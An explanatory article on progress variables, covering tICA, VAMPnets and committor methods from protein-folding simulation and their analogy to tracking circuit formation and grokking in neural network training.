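# Low-Dimensional Progress Variables for Detecting New Mechanisms in Neural Network Training

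## What counts as a progress variable

A progress variable is a quantity, computed from the state of a system, that measures how far a particular transition has gone. Chemists use progress variables to track reactions and protein folding in computer simulations, which record the position of every atom at every moment. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, want a few such numbers for training, so that they can detect a network acquiring a new mechanism before its behaviour changes.

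Chignolin, an artificial protein of ten amino acids, is a common small example in chemistry. *Granger Causality Analysis of Chignolin Folding* uses a 106-microsecond simulation of one variant in water, saved as 534,743 frames. In that time the chain folds into a hairpin and unfolds several times. Thousands of atoms move from frame to frame, most of them in the water, and nearly all of this movement is unrelated to folding. To measure how far the chain has folded, a chemist must first choose what to compute from the atoms' coordinates.

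In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They used the name grokking for generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. For most of that run, the accuracy curves did not show whether the network was making useful progress.

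### Trajectories, states and barriers

The positions of N atoms are given by 3N numbers, so a simulation traces a trajectory through a space of 3N dimensions. A collective variable is any function of those coordinates that describes the molecule with few numbers, such as the distance between two atoms. Proteins spend most of their time in metastable states, which are regions where they stay for a long time before moving to another. The protein chignolin has two obvious ones, folded and unfolded. The arrangements between them are energetically unfavourable, so the molecule crosses this energy barrier only when random thermal motion carries it over.

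These crossings are slow compared with everything else. Kolloff and Olsson (2022), in *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems*, put side-chain rotation at picoseconds to nanoseconds and the movement of whole protein domains at milliseconds to seconds, or even minutes. Direct simulations that reach microseconds therefore seldom contain enough crossings to estimate their rate, as *Using Time Dependent Rate Analysis* points out.

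A reaction coordinate is a collective variable that captures the progress of one specific transition. Usage is loose here. *AI‐Physics‐Experiment Trinity for Integrated Protein Dynamics Modeling* treats the two terms as near-synonyms, while Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, keep them apart and warn that the height of a barrier can depend on the variable chosen. The reason is in the definition. Up to a constant, the free energy along a collective variable x is

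$$F(x) = -k_B T \ln P(x),$$

where P(x) is the probability of finding the molecule at the value x, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A barrier is a range of x that the molecule rarely visits. If a badly chosen x gives the same value to folded chains and half-folded ones, P(x) lumps them together and the barrier can vanish from the plot, although the molecule crosses as seldom as before.

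Training also traces a trajectory through a space with one dimension for each of the network's weights. The network's behaviour depends on these weights, and the transformer that Power and colleagues used has about 400,000 of them. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's errors. A step usually uses only a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, so the changes are noisy. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point on the trajectory.

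In the cases of interest, a circuit forms along the path. A circuit is the set of components inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models centres on the induction head. This is an attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier positions in a text) that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, or word piece, and copies what followed it. After "A B C A B" it predicts "C". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that induction heads formed in one set of models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in that window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

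### The correspondence between molecule and training run

Chemists who study energy landscapes have themselves worked out much of the correspondence between molecules and neural networks. In *Perspective*, Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) treat the loss as energy and the weights as atomic coordinates. Minima of the loss correspond to stable structures, and the saddle points between them correspond to the transition states a molecule passes through. They ran their molecular search methods on tiny networks and found 162 minima with three hidden units and 19,045 with six. As far as they knew, nobody had yet interpreted the counterpart of a molecular rearrangement, which matters most for a progress variable. The obvious candidate for that counterpart is the formation of a circuit.

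| Molecule | Training run |
|---|---|
| Atomic positions | Weights |
| Potential energy | Loss, including any penalty on large weights |
| Saved frame | Checkpoint |
| Thermal noise | Minibatch noise |
| Temperature | Learning rate divided by batch size |
| Unfolded state | Plateau before generalisation |
| Energy barrier | Barrier in the loss, if there is one |
| Folded state | Finished circuit |
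| Reaction coordinate | Progress measure |

This is an analogy, and each row needs its own test. The rows on noise and barriers have been tested most directly. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a linear network of 170 weights, starting it in a metastable state. It stayed there for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data) before escaping abruptly; from a random start it converged in about ten. When they varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape time was linear in batch size over learning rate. Arrhenius's law for chemical reactions has the same form, with temperature in place of learning rate over batch size. This shows that noise can carry a network over a barrier after a long, grokking-like delay. But Ersoy and Wiesner put the network in the metastable state themselves, and they did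 not vary the batch size.

Ordinary grokking does not seem to need noise. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) computed every step on the entire training set, which removes minibatch noise, and their networks still grokked consistently. They attribute the change largely to weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, and this looks more like a gradual change than a chance jump. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) gives noise a role but concludes that thermal energy alone is not enough and that the optimiser has to channel it in particular directions.

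There is no agreement about the barrier either. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as escape from a metastable regime. *Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models* (2023) cautions that the molecular notion of a barrier to be overcome between two minima has no direct meaning in machine learning. However, a progress variable does not need a barrier. If a circuit grows steadily under a constant pull, we can still measure its growth, probably more easily than a rare random crossing.

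### Where the term "progress measure" comes from

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term to this field in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, to describe a quantity that grows steadily while the training curve stays flat. They trained networks on sparse parities. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them; the network has to find out which k. The product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, so a partly correct set predicts no better than chance. Accuracy therefore stays at chance for a long time and then rises sharply.

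Barak and colleagues traced the network's success to a small bias in the gradient, which from the start differs in size between the relevant bits and the others. Training amplifies that difference step by step, long before it affects any answer. The largest change in any one weight since the start of training is a crude measure of this progress. It behaves differently when the network is learning a parity than when it is training on pure noise. The results also count against blind search, in which the network wanders until it finds the right bits. Under blind search some runs should succeed early, but none did in a million trials. The timing also depended mainly on the initial weights: runs that shared a starting point but saw different random data finished at similar times.

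They defined progress measures as scalar functions of the training state, such as the weights, that predict the time to successful convergence. Nanda and colleagues later asked for metrics that "precede and are causally linked to" the jump and vary more smoothly than it does. Barez and colleagues describe a scalar defined on a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. Neither later definition requires forecasting, and the reason is practical. Nanda and colleagues state that they cannot use their metrics to predict when the jump will come, so these metrics, the most famous in the field, do not fully meet the original definition.

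### Five demands

Between them, these definitions and the chemists' practice yield five demands on a progress variable.

A progress variable should have a *lead*, meaning that it moves before behaviour does. Nanda and colleagues studied addition modulo 113, and in their main run the generalising circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen examples stayed flat. Their restricted loss, which scores the network using only the part of its output that the finished circuit produces, began to fall during that period. It did move before behaviour, but they could compute it only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way.

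*Specificity* means that the variable responds to the mechanism in question and to little else. The protein chignolin collapses into a compact shape before its stabilising contacts settle, so a measure of compactness would make folding look mostly complete when the chain had only collapsed. The sum of squared weights has the same weakness in grokking. It falls while the circuit forms and falls faster while weight decay removes the memorised answers, so we can't tell from a drop which of the two is happening.

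The strictest requirement is *sufficiency*, which means that states with the same value of the variable should have the same prospects. Test accuracy fails this requirement badly. In the run just described, the network did about equally poorly on unseen sums at epochs 2,000 and 9,000, but at epoch 9,000 it was about to generalise. In chemistry, the committor meets the requirement by construction. It is the probability that a trajectory started from a given state reaches the end state before it returns to the start state.

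Variables other than the committor can easily miss progress. The protein chignolin, for example, has two folding routes, one marked by early formation of the turn and the other by early pairing of the strands (Guadagnin Pattaro, Menichetti and Potestio, 2026, *Detailed Insight into the Chignolin Folding Process*). A variable that tracked only the turn would rate a chain well along the second route no higher than one that had not started folding. *Molecular Simulations of Cotranslational Protein Folding* describes a long-running dispute over a popular variable, the fraction of native contacts, which measures the share of the folded structure's contacts already in place. Even the committor, though sufficient, does not by itself explain which parts of the molecule drive folding, as Guadagnin Pattaro and colleagues note.

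Testing for a *causal connection* requires intervening on whatever the progress variable summarises and checking whether the transition responds. Li and Ma (2025) did this for two proteins in *Enhanced sampling of protein conformational changes via true reaction coordinates*. Applying force along the true reaction coordinates sped up their conformational changes by factors of 10⁵ to 10¹⁵ and kept the molecules on natural pathways, whereas applying it along coordinates chosen from experience produced unphysical motion.

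The closest equivalent for networks is an experiment by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, described by Barez and colleagues, that changed the architecture so an induction circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and the jump in this ability came sooner in deeper models. Deleting an induction head from a trained model is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint.

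The last requirement is *transfer*, which means that the variable should also work on new runs. Every simulation of chignolin folds the same chain into the same hairpin, so a coordinate fitted on some trajectories has a fair chance of working on others. But the modular-addition circuit uses waves of a few key frequencies, and these differ between random seeds. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, while a run with another seed used 2, 9, 19 and 31. A measure based only on the first set would miss the circuit in the second run entirely. To fix this, Nanda and colleagues suggest in a footnote deleting each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn, recording the loss each time and taking the largest value. This measure works for any seed, but only for networks that do modular addition with waves.

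## Finding the slowest motions of a molecule

A simulated protein has thousands of possible collective variables, and chemists rarely know in advance which ones track the transition they want to study. They can narrow the choice by looking for the quantities that change most slowly. Molecules rarely cross between metastable states, so a quantity that keeps its value for a long time may reflect which state the molecule is in.

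Time-lagged independent component analysis (tICA) is the standard linear method. It finds the combinations of features that stay correlated with themselves the longest. Engineers first developed methods of this kind to separate mixed signals, as Kolloff and Olsson note, and chemists began applying tICA to proteins in 2011. Two papers then brought it into the modelling of protein motion in 2013. Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues derived it from a variational principle in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, and Schwantes and Pande used it to study the folding of NTL9, a protein of 39 amino acids, in *Improvements in Markov State Model Construction Reveal Many Non-Native Interactions*.

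### From trajectory to timescale

The analyst first chooses features to describe each frame, often hundreds or thousands of them. Raw coordinates change whenever the whole molecule drifts or turns, so the features are usually quantities unaffected by this movement, such as distances between parts of the chain or torsion angles along its backbone. The analyst then subtracts each feature's average over the trajectory, which leaves a list of numbers r(t) for each frame t.

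The next step is to compute two matrices from these numbers:

$$C_{ij}(0) = \langle r_i(t)\, r_j(t) \rangle, \qquad C_{ij}(\tau) = \langle r_i(t)\, r_j(t+\tau) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the trajectory, and τ is the lag time, the interval between the two observations. C(0) is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary together at one moment. C(τ) relates each feature to every feature a time τ later. For a molecule in equilibrium, any motion is as likely as its reverse, so C(τ) should be symmetric. An estimate from finite data is never exactly symmetric, so analysts average it with its transpose.

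The components are the solutions of

$$C(\tau)\,v = \lambda\, C(0)\,v.$$

Each eigenvector v contains one weight per feature, and the weighted sum z(t) = v·r(t) is a candidate collective variable. The eigenvalue λ of v is the correlation between z now and z a time τ later. The largest eigenvalue is the highest autocorrelation that any weighted sum of these features can reach. Each later eigenvalue is the highest that a sum can reach while being uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

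Solving this equation directly can be numerically unstable because many features nearly duplicate one another. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues split it into two easier problems. They first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations ordered by variance, and rescale each combination to variance 1, a step known as whitening. They then find the directions in the whitened data with the highest autocorrelation at lag τ. Whitening removes differences in the size of motions, so only their persistence affects the ranking.

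The last step converts eigenvalues into timescales. If the memory of a motion decays exponentially with timescale t, its autocorrelation at lag τ is e^(−τ/t), and therefore

$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda}.$$

A small example shows how far PCA and tICA can disagree. Take two independent coordinates. One is small and slow, with variance 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.99 from one step to the next. The other is large and fast, with variance 25 and an autocorrelation of 0.5. PCA ranks the fast coordinate first, since it accounts for 25/26 of the total variance, or 96%. At a lag of 10 steps, and with exponential decay, the matrices for tICA are

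$$C(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C(10) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.904 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.024 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing each diagonal entry of C(10) by its counterpart in C(0) gives eigenvalues of about 0.904 and 0.001. The corresponding timescales are about 99.5 steps for the slow coordinate and 1.4 steps for the fast one, so tICA ranks the slow coordinate first. An analyst who kept only the leading principal component would have discarded the slow coordinate.

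Real molecules can behave in the same way. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues studied KID, a peptide of 30 amino acids with no fixed structure, using thousands of 24-nanosecond simulations totaling 168 microseconds. The peptide's largest movements are fast. A model built on the first principal component had no processes slower than 20 nanoseconds, and one built on ten principal components had none slower than 50. A model built on ten tICA components had five processes slower than 100 nanoseconds. The slowest, at about 220 nanoseconds, was the opening and closing of a hinge, accompanied by partial formation of a helix.

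### Why the slowest motions often mark a change of state

Suppose a molecule has two metastable states, and a coordinate takes a different value in each. That coordinate changes only when the molecule crosses between the states, so its autocorrelation decays at the rate of these crossings. A coordinate that describes movement within one state has an autocorrelation that decays much faster. More generally, a molecule with k metastable states has k − 1 slow motions with eigenvalues close to one, and a gap separates these eigenvalues from the rest.

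The exact slowest coordinate is a function of the molecule's whole configuration, usually written ψ₂. (ψ₁ is a constant function, which describes equilibrium.) McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, give a reason to treat ψ₂ as a reaction coordinate. They prove that if we can record only one average over a large collection of copies of the molecule, and must use it to predict how the copies will be distributed later, averaging ψ₂ minimizes the worst-case error. This property is close to sufficiency, and unlike the committor, ψ₂ can be defined without deciding where the start and end states lie.

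Nobody can write down ψ₂ for a protein, but a variational principle makes it possible to compare approximations to it. In words, no trial coordinate can appear slower than the slowest real motion. For any function f of the configuration with average zero,

$$\frac{\langle f(x_t)\, f(x_{t+\tau}) \rangle}{\langle f(x_t)^2 \rangle} \;\le\; e^{-\tau/t_2},$$

where t₂ is the true timescale of the slowest motion, and the two sides are equal only if f is ψ₂ up to a constant factor. Of two candidates, the one with the higher autocorrelation is the better approximation. tICA finds the best candidate among all weighted sums of the chosen features. The inequality concerns exact equilibrium averages, though. A flexible function fitted to a short trajectory can exceed the limit by fitting noise, so careful analysts compute the score on data that they held back from the fit.

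A weighted sum of distances often approximates ψ₂ poorly, because ψ₂ tends to stay nearly constant within each state and change abruptly between states. The timescales from tICA are therefore usually much too short. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues use tICA only to reduce the number of dimensions, and then build a Markov state model in the smaller space. They group similar frames into about a thousand clusters, count the transitions between clusters at lag τ, and calculate the timescales from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix of transition probabilities. A function that is constant on each cluster can fit the abrupt change in ψ₂ much better than a weighted sum of distances can. Their figures for KID come from such models.

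Zhang and Schütte (2023) show in *Understanding recent deep-learning techniques for identifying collective variables of molecular dynamics* that a simplified motion along a few collective variables never relaxes more slowly than the full motion, and generally relaxes too fast. The error disappears when the variables are the slowest eigenfunctions. A poor choice of variables can therefore hide slow relaxation, just as it can hide a free-energy barrier.

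### Motion that is not reversible

Averaging C(τ) with its transpose amounts to adding a time-reversed copy of the trajectory. This does no harm if the molecule is in equilibrium. But if an outside force drives the molecule through three states in a fixed order, from A to B to C and back to A, the averaging removes the direction of the cycle, because A then leads to C as often as it leads to B.

The variational approach to Markov processes (VAMP), which Wu and Noé introduced in 2017, drops the assumption of reversibility. It keeps separate covariance matrices for the earlier observations, C₀₀, and the later ones, C_ττ, and leaves the matrix that connects them, C₀τ, as it is. It then computes the singular values of

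$$\tilde{K} = C_{00}^{-1/2}\; C_{0\tau}\; C_{\tau\tau}^{-1/2}.$$

The largest singular value is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the features now and a weighted sum of them a time τ later. The two sums may use different weights, whereas tICA uses the same weights at both times. This calculation is called canonical correlation analysis. The VAMP-2 score is the sum of the squared leading singular values. Like the autocorrelation above, it has an upper limit, so it can rank competing models.

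VAMP and tICA give identical results if the data are reversible. Otherwise, a VAMP singular value measures how well the present predicts the future, and the formula for converting eigenvalues into timescales doesn't apply. A high singular value also does not necessarily indicate a metastable state, since a steady drift is predictable too.

### Neural networks in place of weighted sums

*VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* (Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues, 2018) introduced VAMPnets, which replace the weighted sums with a neural network. One copy of the network receives the molecule's configuration at time t, and an identical copy receives its configuration at t + τ. Each copy's outputs are positive and add up to one, so we can read them as the probabilities that the molecule belongs to each of a few states. Training adjusts the network to raise the VAMP-2 score of these outputs,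 and nobody has to label the states beforehand.

Mardt and colleagues applied this to a 1.11-millisecond simulation of NTL9, using 111,000 frames, 666 contacts between amino acids and a lag of 10 nanoseconds. With two outputs, the network separated the folded protein from the unfolded one. With five, it divided the folded state into two and the unfolded state into three. One of those three was a misfolded form with a sheet that the native protein lacks. The timescales matched those of a conventional Markov state model with 40 states.

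However, training does not always succeed. On alanine dipeptide, a molecule with only ten heavy atoms, fewer than 40% of runs found all three of the slowest processes, even at the most favourable lag times. Most of the failed runs missed the rarest process. A single run that finds no sign of a transition is therefore weak evidence that the transition does not occur.

Deep-TICA, a closely related method, uses a neural network to compute features and tICA to combine them, and trains the network to increase the resulting eigenvalues. Zhang and Schütte group it with VAMPnets among the methods that approximate the eigenfunctions of the dynamics. They contrast these methods with autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it.

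A time-lagged autoencoder compresses the configuration at time t and tries to reconstruct the one at t + τ. It seems reasonable to expect the compressed number to be slow, since a fast coordinate says little about the future. But Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery*, showed that in general it is a mixture of slow motion and large motion. For two independent coordinates and a linear network that keeps one of them, the smallest possible error is

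$$\text{total variance} - \sigma^2 A^2,$$

where σ² is the variance of the coordinate kept and A is its autocorrelation at lag τ. A large variance can make up for a low autocorrelation. In the example with variances of 1 and 25, σ²A² at a lag of one step is 0.98 for the slow coordinate and 6.25 for the fast one, so the autoencoder keeps the fast one. Only from a lag of three steps does it prefer the slow one.

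Whitening the input solves this problem for linear networks but not for nonlinear ones. Chen and colleagues showed this with a particle in two concentric ring-shaped valleys separated by a barrier. Crossing between the rings has a timescale of about 105,000 steps, compared with about 4,700 for travelling around a ring. Even with whitened input, the autoencoder mostly encoded the particle's angle. Knowing which ring the particle is on barely helps to reconstruct its position, because the average position on either ring is the centre. A variant of VAMPnets trained only on autocorrelation recovered the crossing from the same data.

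### When the slowest motion is not folding

Even a perfect estimate of the slowest motion is useful only if that motion is the one of interest. Husic and Noé (2019), in *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates*, give a clear case where it was not. They analysed a single 125-microsecond trajectory of the villin headpiece, a protein fragment of 35 amino acids, in which it folds and unfolds 34 times. They kept one frame every 2 nanoseconds and used a lag time of 50 nanoseconds. For features, they chose every third amino acid along the chain and took the 66 pairwise distances between these twelve amino acids.

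The first tICA component separated a rare misfolded structure from everything else, and the second separated the folded state from the unfolded one. An analyst who used the first component as a progress variable for folding would have seen it barely change during most of the 68 transitions.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If a molecule spends a fraction p of a trajectory of length T in some state, and enters or leaves that state n times in all, a two-state model gives a timescale of

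$$t \approx \frac{2p(1-p)\,T}{n}.$$

A network that Husic and Noé trained later assigned 26.8% of the frames to the folded state. With 68 crossings, this gives a folding timescale of about 0.7 microseconds. The misfolded structure made up about 4.6% of the frames. If the chain had spent all that time in a single visit, the apparent timescale would be about 5.5 microseconds, and the structure would still outrank folding if the chain visited it seven times or fewer. A state can therefore rank highly because crossings are rare, whether or not the state matters. An estimate based on one visit is also very uncertain, because a second visit might have been ten times shorter.

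Other proteins show the same pattern. In an earlier folding dataset, the method of McGibbon and colleagues picked out an irrelevant contraction of one distance instead of folding. They also point out that any protein containing the amino acid proline has a very slow rotation about the bond before the proline, with a barrier of about 20 kilocalories per mole. This rotation is typically much slower than folding, so it will rank first in a long enough simulation. For NTL9, Schwantes and Pande found many slow timescales associated with compact structures that had the wrong contacts.

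Sometimes the slowest motion is folding. For NTL9, *A Simulation-Free Topological Basis for Building Compact Koopman Models of Protein Folding* reports a folding timescale of 18.5 microseconds and finds that the slowest mode corresponds well to the fraction of native contacts. That fraction does not capture the intermediates and traps along the way. We know the mode is folding only because we can compare it with the folded structure.

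The simplest remedy is to inspect several components and ignore the unwanted ones. This is enough for a plot, but the unwanted motion still affects any model whose training rewards slowness. Husic and Noé therefore use deflation, in which they fit each feature to the unwanted component by least squares and keep only the remainder. The unwanted motion then has an eigenvalue of zero and is indistinguishable from noise in later steps. A VAMPnet with two states had separated the misfolded structure from all other frames. After deflation, the same settings generally separated folded from unfolded frames, although many misfolded frames were grouped with the folded ones.

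Deflation requires someone to decide first which motion is unwanted, and Husic and Noé describe this choice as subjective. They could make it because they knew what folded villin looks like, but a researcher looking for a mechanism that nobody has described has no such reference.

### Dependence on features, lag time and sampling

tICA can find only motions that its features record. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues show this with a short peptide that carries a fluorescent dye. Its slowest motion, with a timescale of about 25 nanoseconds, takes the side chain of a tryptophan from one face of the flat dye to the other. The distances between the parts are similar on both faces, so a model built on 66 distances missed the process. Adding nine numbers for the position and orientation of the tryptophan revealed it.

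Researchers have not agreed on a set of features even for a single protein. For NTL9, Mardt and colleagues used 666 contacts, *Random Functions as Data Compressors for Machine Learning of Molecular Processes* starts from 6,786, and *The Role of the Electronic Structure during Protein Folding* uses the backbone angles. One way to choose is to compute the variational score for each set on held-out data and pick the set with the highest score. But a higher score means that the features capture slower or more predictable motion, so this method can favour features that describe an irrelevant process particularly well.

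When many features are used, a component is hard to interpret because it typically gives some weight to all of them. McGibbon and colleagues add a penalty that drives most weights to zero, leaving a coordinate built from a few distances or angles. They suggest choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest. A coordinate with few features is easier to check against a proposed mechanism, but it can still describe the wrong motion.

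At short lag times, many motions still have large eigenvalues, so the slow ones are hard to tell apart from the rest. At long lags, even a slow motion has lost most of its correlation, and noise hides what remains. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation at several lags and look for a range where the estimated timescales stop changing. In *Relaxation mode analysis for molecular dynamics simulations of proteins*, the timescales of a simple Markov state model rise slowly towards such a plateau as the lag increases. For KID, the slowest timescale stopped changing at lags of 2 to 5 nanoseconds, far below the 220 nanoseconds of the process itself.

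A second check is the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. If the future depends only on the present state, applying a model for lag τ five times, for example, should give the same result as a model estimated directly at lag 5τ. A clear disagreement means that the chosen variables leave out something that influences what happens next. Agreement supports the model as a description of the dynamics, but it does not show that the slowest motion is folding, because a model of an irrelevant motion can also pass.

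None of these checks can supply transitions that are missing from the simulation. Bonati, Trizio and colleagues (2023), in *A unified framework for machine learning collective variables for enhanced sampling simulations*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding good collective variables requires data in which the molecule crosses between its states, and producing such data usually requires good collective variables. A chemist can start with a provisional variable, chosen by intuition or by training a classifier to tell known states apart. The chemist then applies an artificial force along it to provoke crossings, computes a better variable from the new data, and repeats. But the force also changes how long the molecule stays in each state, and tICA depends on the natural timing, which chemists can recover only approximately.

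## The committor as a test of a reaction coordinate

If a chemist already knows the start and end states of a transition, the search for slow motions is optional, because the committor measures progress between those states directly. With start state A and end state B, the committor of a configuration x is

$$q(x) = P(\text{a trajectory from } x \text{ enters B before A}).$$

The trajectory starts from the positions in x, with random velocities typical of the temperature. The committor is 0 inside A and 1 inside B. If a half-folded chain has q = 0.3, 30% of the trajectories that start from it fold before they unfold. Because q is defined for one chosen transition, it cannot describe a rare misfolded structure instead, as the first tICA component did for villin.

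Letting a moment pass does not, on average, change the chance of ending in B. For any configuration outside both states, q must therefore equal the average of q one moment later. Suppose also that friction is strong enough for the molecule to forget its velocity almost at once. In one dimension, with energy U(x) and β = 1/(k_B T), the condition then becomes q″ = βU′q′, so the slope of q is proportional to exp(βU). If A ends at a and B begins at b,

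$$q(x) = \frac{\int_a^x e^{\beta U(y)}\,dy}{\int_a^b e^{\beta U(y)}\,dy}.$$

If U is constant, the formula reduces to (x − a)/(b − a), the fraction of the distance covered. Suppose instead that a barrier raises U by 5 k_B T across the middle third of the interval. The three thirds then contribute to the integral in the ratio 1 : 148 : 1. A particle at the end of the first third has covered 33% of the distance, but its committor is 1/150, or less than 0.7%. By the end of the middle third, the committor has risen to 149/150.

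*Computing the Committor with the Committor* (Kang, Trizio and Parrinello, 2024) gives the corresponding equation for any number of dimensions and notes that it can be solved directly only for very simple models.

The committor also defines the transition state as the set of configurations with q = 0.5, from which the molecule is equally likely to go either way. A protein can have many quite different configurations with q = 0.5, whereas chemists traditionally looked for a single saddle point on the energy surface. Some of these configurations have such high energy that the molecule practically never visits them, so Kang and colleagues also take into account how often the molecule visits a configuration.

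### Shooting and the histogram test

The most direct way to estimate q is shooting. The chemist starts n trajectories from the same configuration with fresh random velocities, stops each one when it enters A or B, and counts the arrivals in B. Each trajectory is like the toss of a biased coin, so the standard error of the estimated fraction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

At q = 0.5 this is 0.05 with 100 trajectories and 0.11 with 20.

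Shooting can test a proposed reaction coordinate. The chemist collects many configurations at the coordinate's middle value, usually the top of the free-energy barrier along it, and estimates q for each. The coordinate passes if all of them have q near 0.5, which gives a histogram with a single peak about as wide as the shooting error. It fails if half have q near 0 and half near 1, because configurations with the same coordinate value have then already committed to different sides. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the histogram. The test checks the sufficiency requirement at one value of the variable.

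Alanine dipeptide shows how a sensible coordinate can fail. Chemists usually describe its shape with two backbone twist angles, φ and ψ, which cleanly separate its two stable shapes. As Mori and colleagues recount, Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler took configurations near the saddle point on the φ–ψ free-energy surface and found committors spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. A peak at 0.5 appeared only when they included a third angle, θ.

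Mori and colleagues later estimated the committors of 2,000 configurations by running 100 trajectories from each. The configurations with q near 0.5 were widely scattered on a plot of φ against ψ but lay along a clear line on a plot of φ against θ. A pair of variables can therefore distinguish the start from the end perfectly and still fail to track progress between them.

### Learning the committor from shooting outcomes

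Estimating the committor separately for each configuration wastes information, because similar configurations usually have similar committors. Jung, Covino and Hummer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Assists Discovery of Reaction Coordinates and Mechanisms*, instead trained a neural network on the outcomes of only two trajectories from each configuration. Two outcomes give a very poor estimate of one configuration's committor, but the network combines evidence from many configurations.

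If n_A trajectories from x end in A and n_B end in B, the probability of that result is proportional to

$$q(x)^{n_B}\,(1-q(x))^{n_A}.$$

Training looks for the function q that makes all the recorded outcomes together as probable as possible. The network does not output q itself. It outputs the logit, g = ln(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. The loss is then

$$\sum_i \left[\, n_B^{(i)} \ln\!\left(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\right) + n_A^{(i)} \ln\!\left(1+e^{g(x_i)}\right) \right].$$

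The logit helps because q barely changes near either state. An increase in q from 0.001 to 0.01 is only 0.009, but it raises the logit by 2.3. An increase from 0.01 to 0.1 raises it by about the same amount, 2.4. A network that outputs the logit can therefore represent progress far from the transition state.

The network also helps choose where to shoot next. From each configuration, the algorithm runs one trajectory forward in time and one backward, and joins them. The joined path connects A and B only if the two halves end in different states, which has probability 2q(1 − q). This probability peaks at one half, when q = 0.5. The algorithm therefore favours configurations with predicted q near 0.5, then adds the new outcomes to its data and retrains the network. In one test system, only two of the 42 coordinates affected the transition. Nearly half of the attempts produced a transition,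 and the trained network relied on those two coordinates.

Jung, Covino and colleagues later ran a larger test in *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* (2021). One of their systems was a lithium ion and a chloride ion that pair up in water. The network received the distance between the ions and 220 numbers that describe the surrounding water. To check its predictions, the team started 500 simulations from each of 763 configurations that were absent from the training data. The predicted and observed committors agreed.

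They then looked for simple formulas to replace the network. A formula that used only the distance between the ions worked when they were far apart but failed close to the bound state, where water molecules around the lithium must make room for the chloride. A formula that also included three water variables was accurate at all distances. Although the network had trained on a single pair of ions, it also correctly predicted committors for 724 configurations from a concentrated solution.

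### The variational route

It is also possible to learn q without any shooting. Among all functions that equal 0 in A and 1 in B, the committor is the one that minimizes

$$K[q] = \left\langle |\nabla q(x)|^2 \right\rangle,$$

where the average is over the configurations that the molecule visits in equilibrium, and the gradient takes account of the atoms' masses. The result assumes strong friction, as the one-dimensional formula did. Any candidate function has to climb from 0 to 1 somewhere, and a steep slope adds more to K in places that the molecule visits often. The cheapest place to climb is the barrier, which the molecule rarely visits.

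This creates a practical problem, since an ordinary simulation collects almost no data on the barrier. Kang and colleagues solve it by adding an artificial energy to the simulation,

$$V(x) = -k_B T \ln |\nabla q(x)|^2.$$

The bias pushes the molecule out of A and B and towards the region where the current estimate of q rises fastest. The first estimate is a classifier trained to tell A from B. The method then reweights the new configurations from the biased simulation to undo the effect of the bias, and retrains the network on them.

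They tested the method on the Müller–Brown potential, an artificial two-dimensional landscape with a reference solution. The initial classifier had K = 77.8. One round of biased sampling reduced this to 4.71 and three rounds to 4.48, compared with 4.18 for the reference. They also applied the histogram test, running 100 trajectories from each of 500 configurations with predicted q between 0.45 and 0.55. If the predictions are right, the committor estimates from these trajectories should form a single peak with a standard deviation of about 0.06, mostly due to shooting error.

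The minimum of K can also rank variables, since adding a relevant variable lowers it. For alanine dipeptide, Kang and colleagues started with φ and tried adding each of the other angles. Adding θ lowered the minimum by far the most, which agrees with the histogram test.

They also studied the protein chignolin, using the distances between its ten amino acids as inputs. The turn of the hairpin had already formed in all the transition-state configurations they collected. Yet none of the distances associated with the turn were important to the network, because many unfolded chains have the turn too. The configurations fell into two groups, one in which the third amino acid had bonded to the sixth and one in which it had bonded to the eighth. The folded protein has both bonds, and unfolded chains rarely have either. A variable that tracked only the turn could therefore overstate progress or miss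 it.

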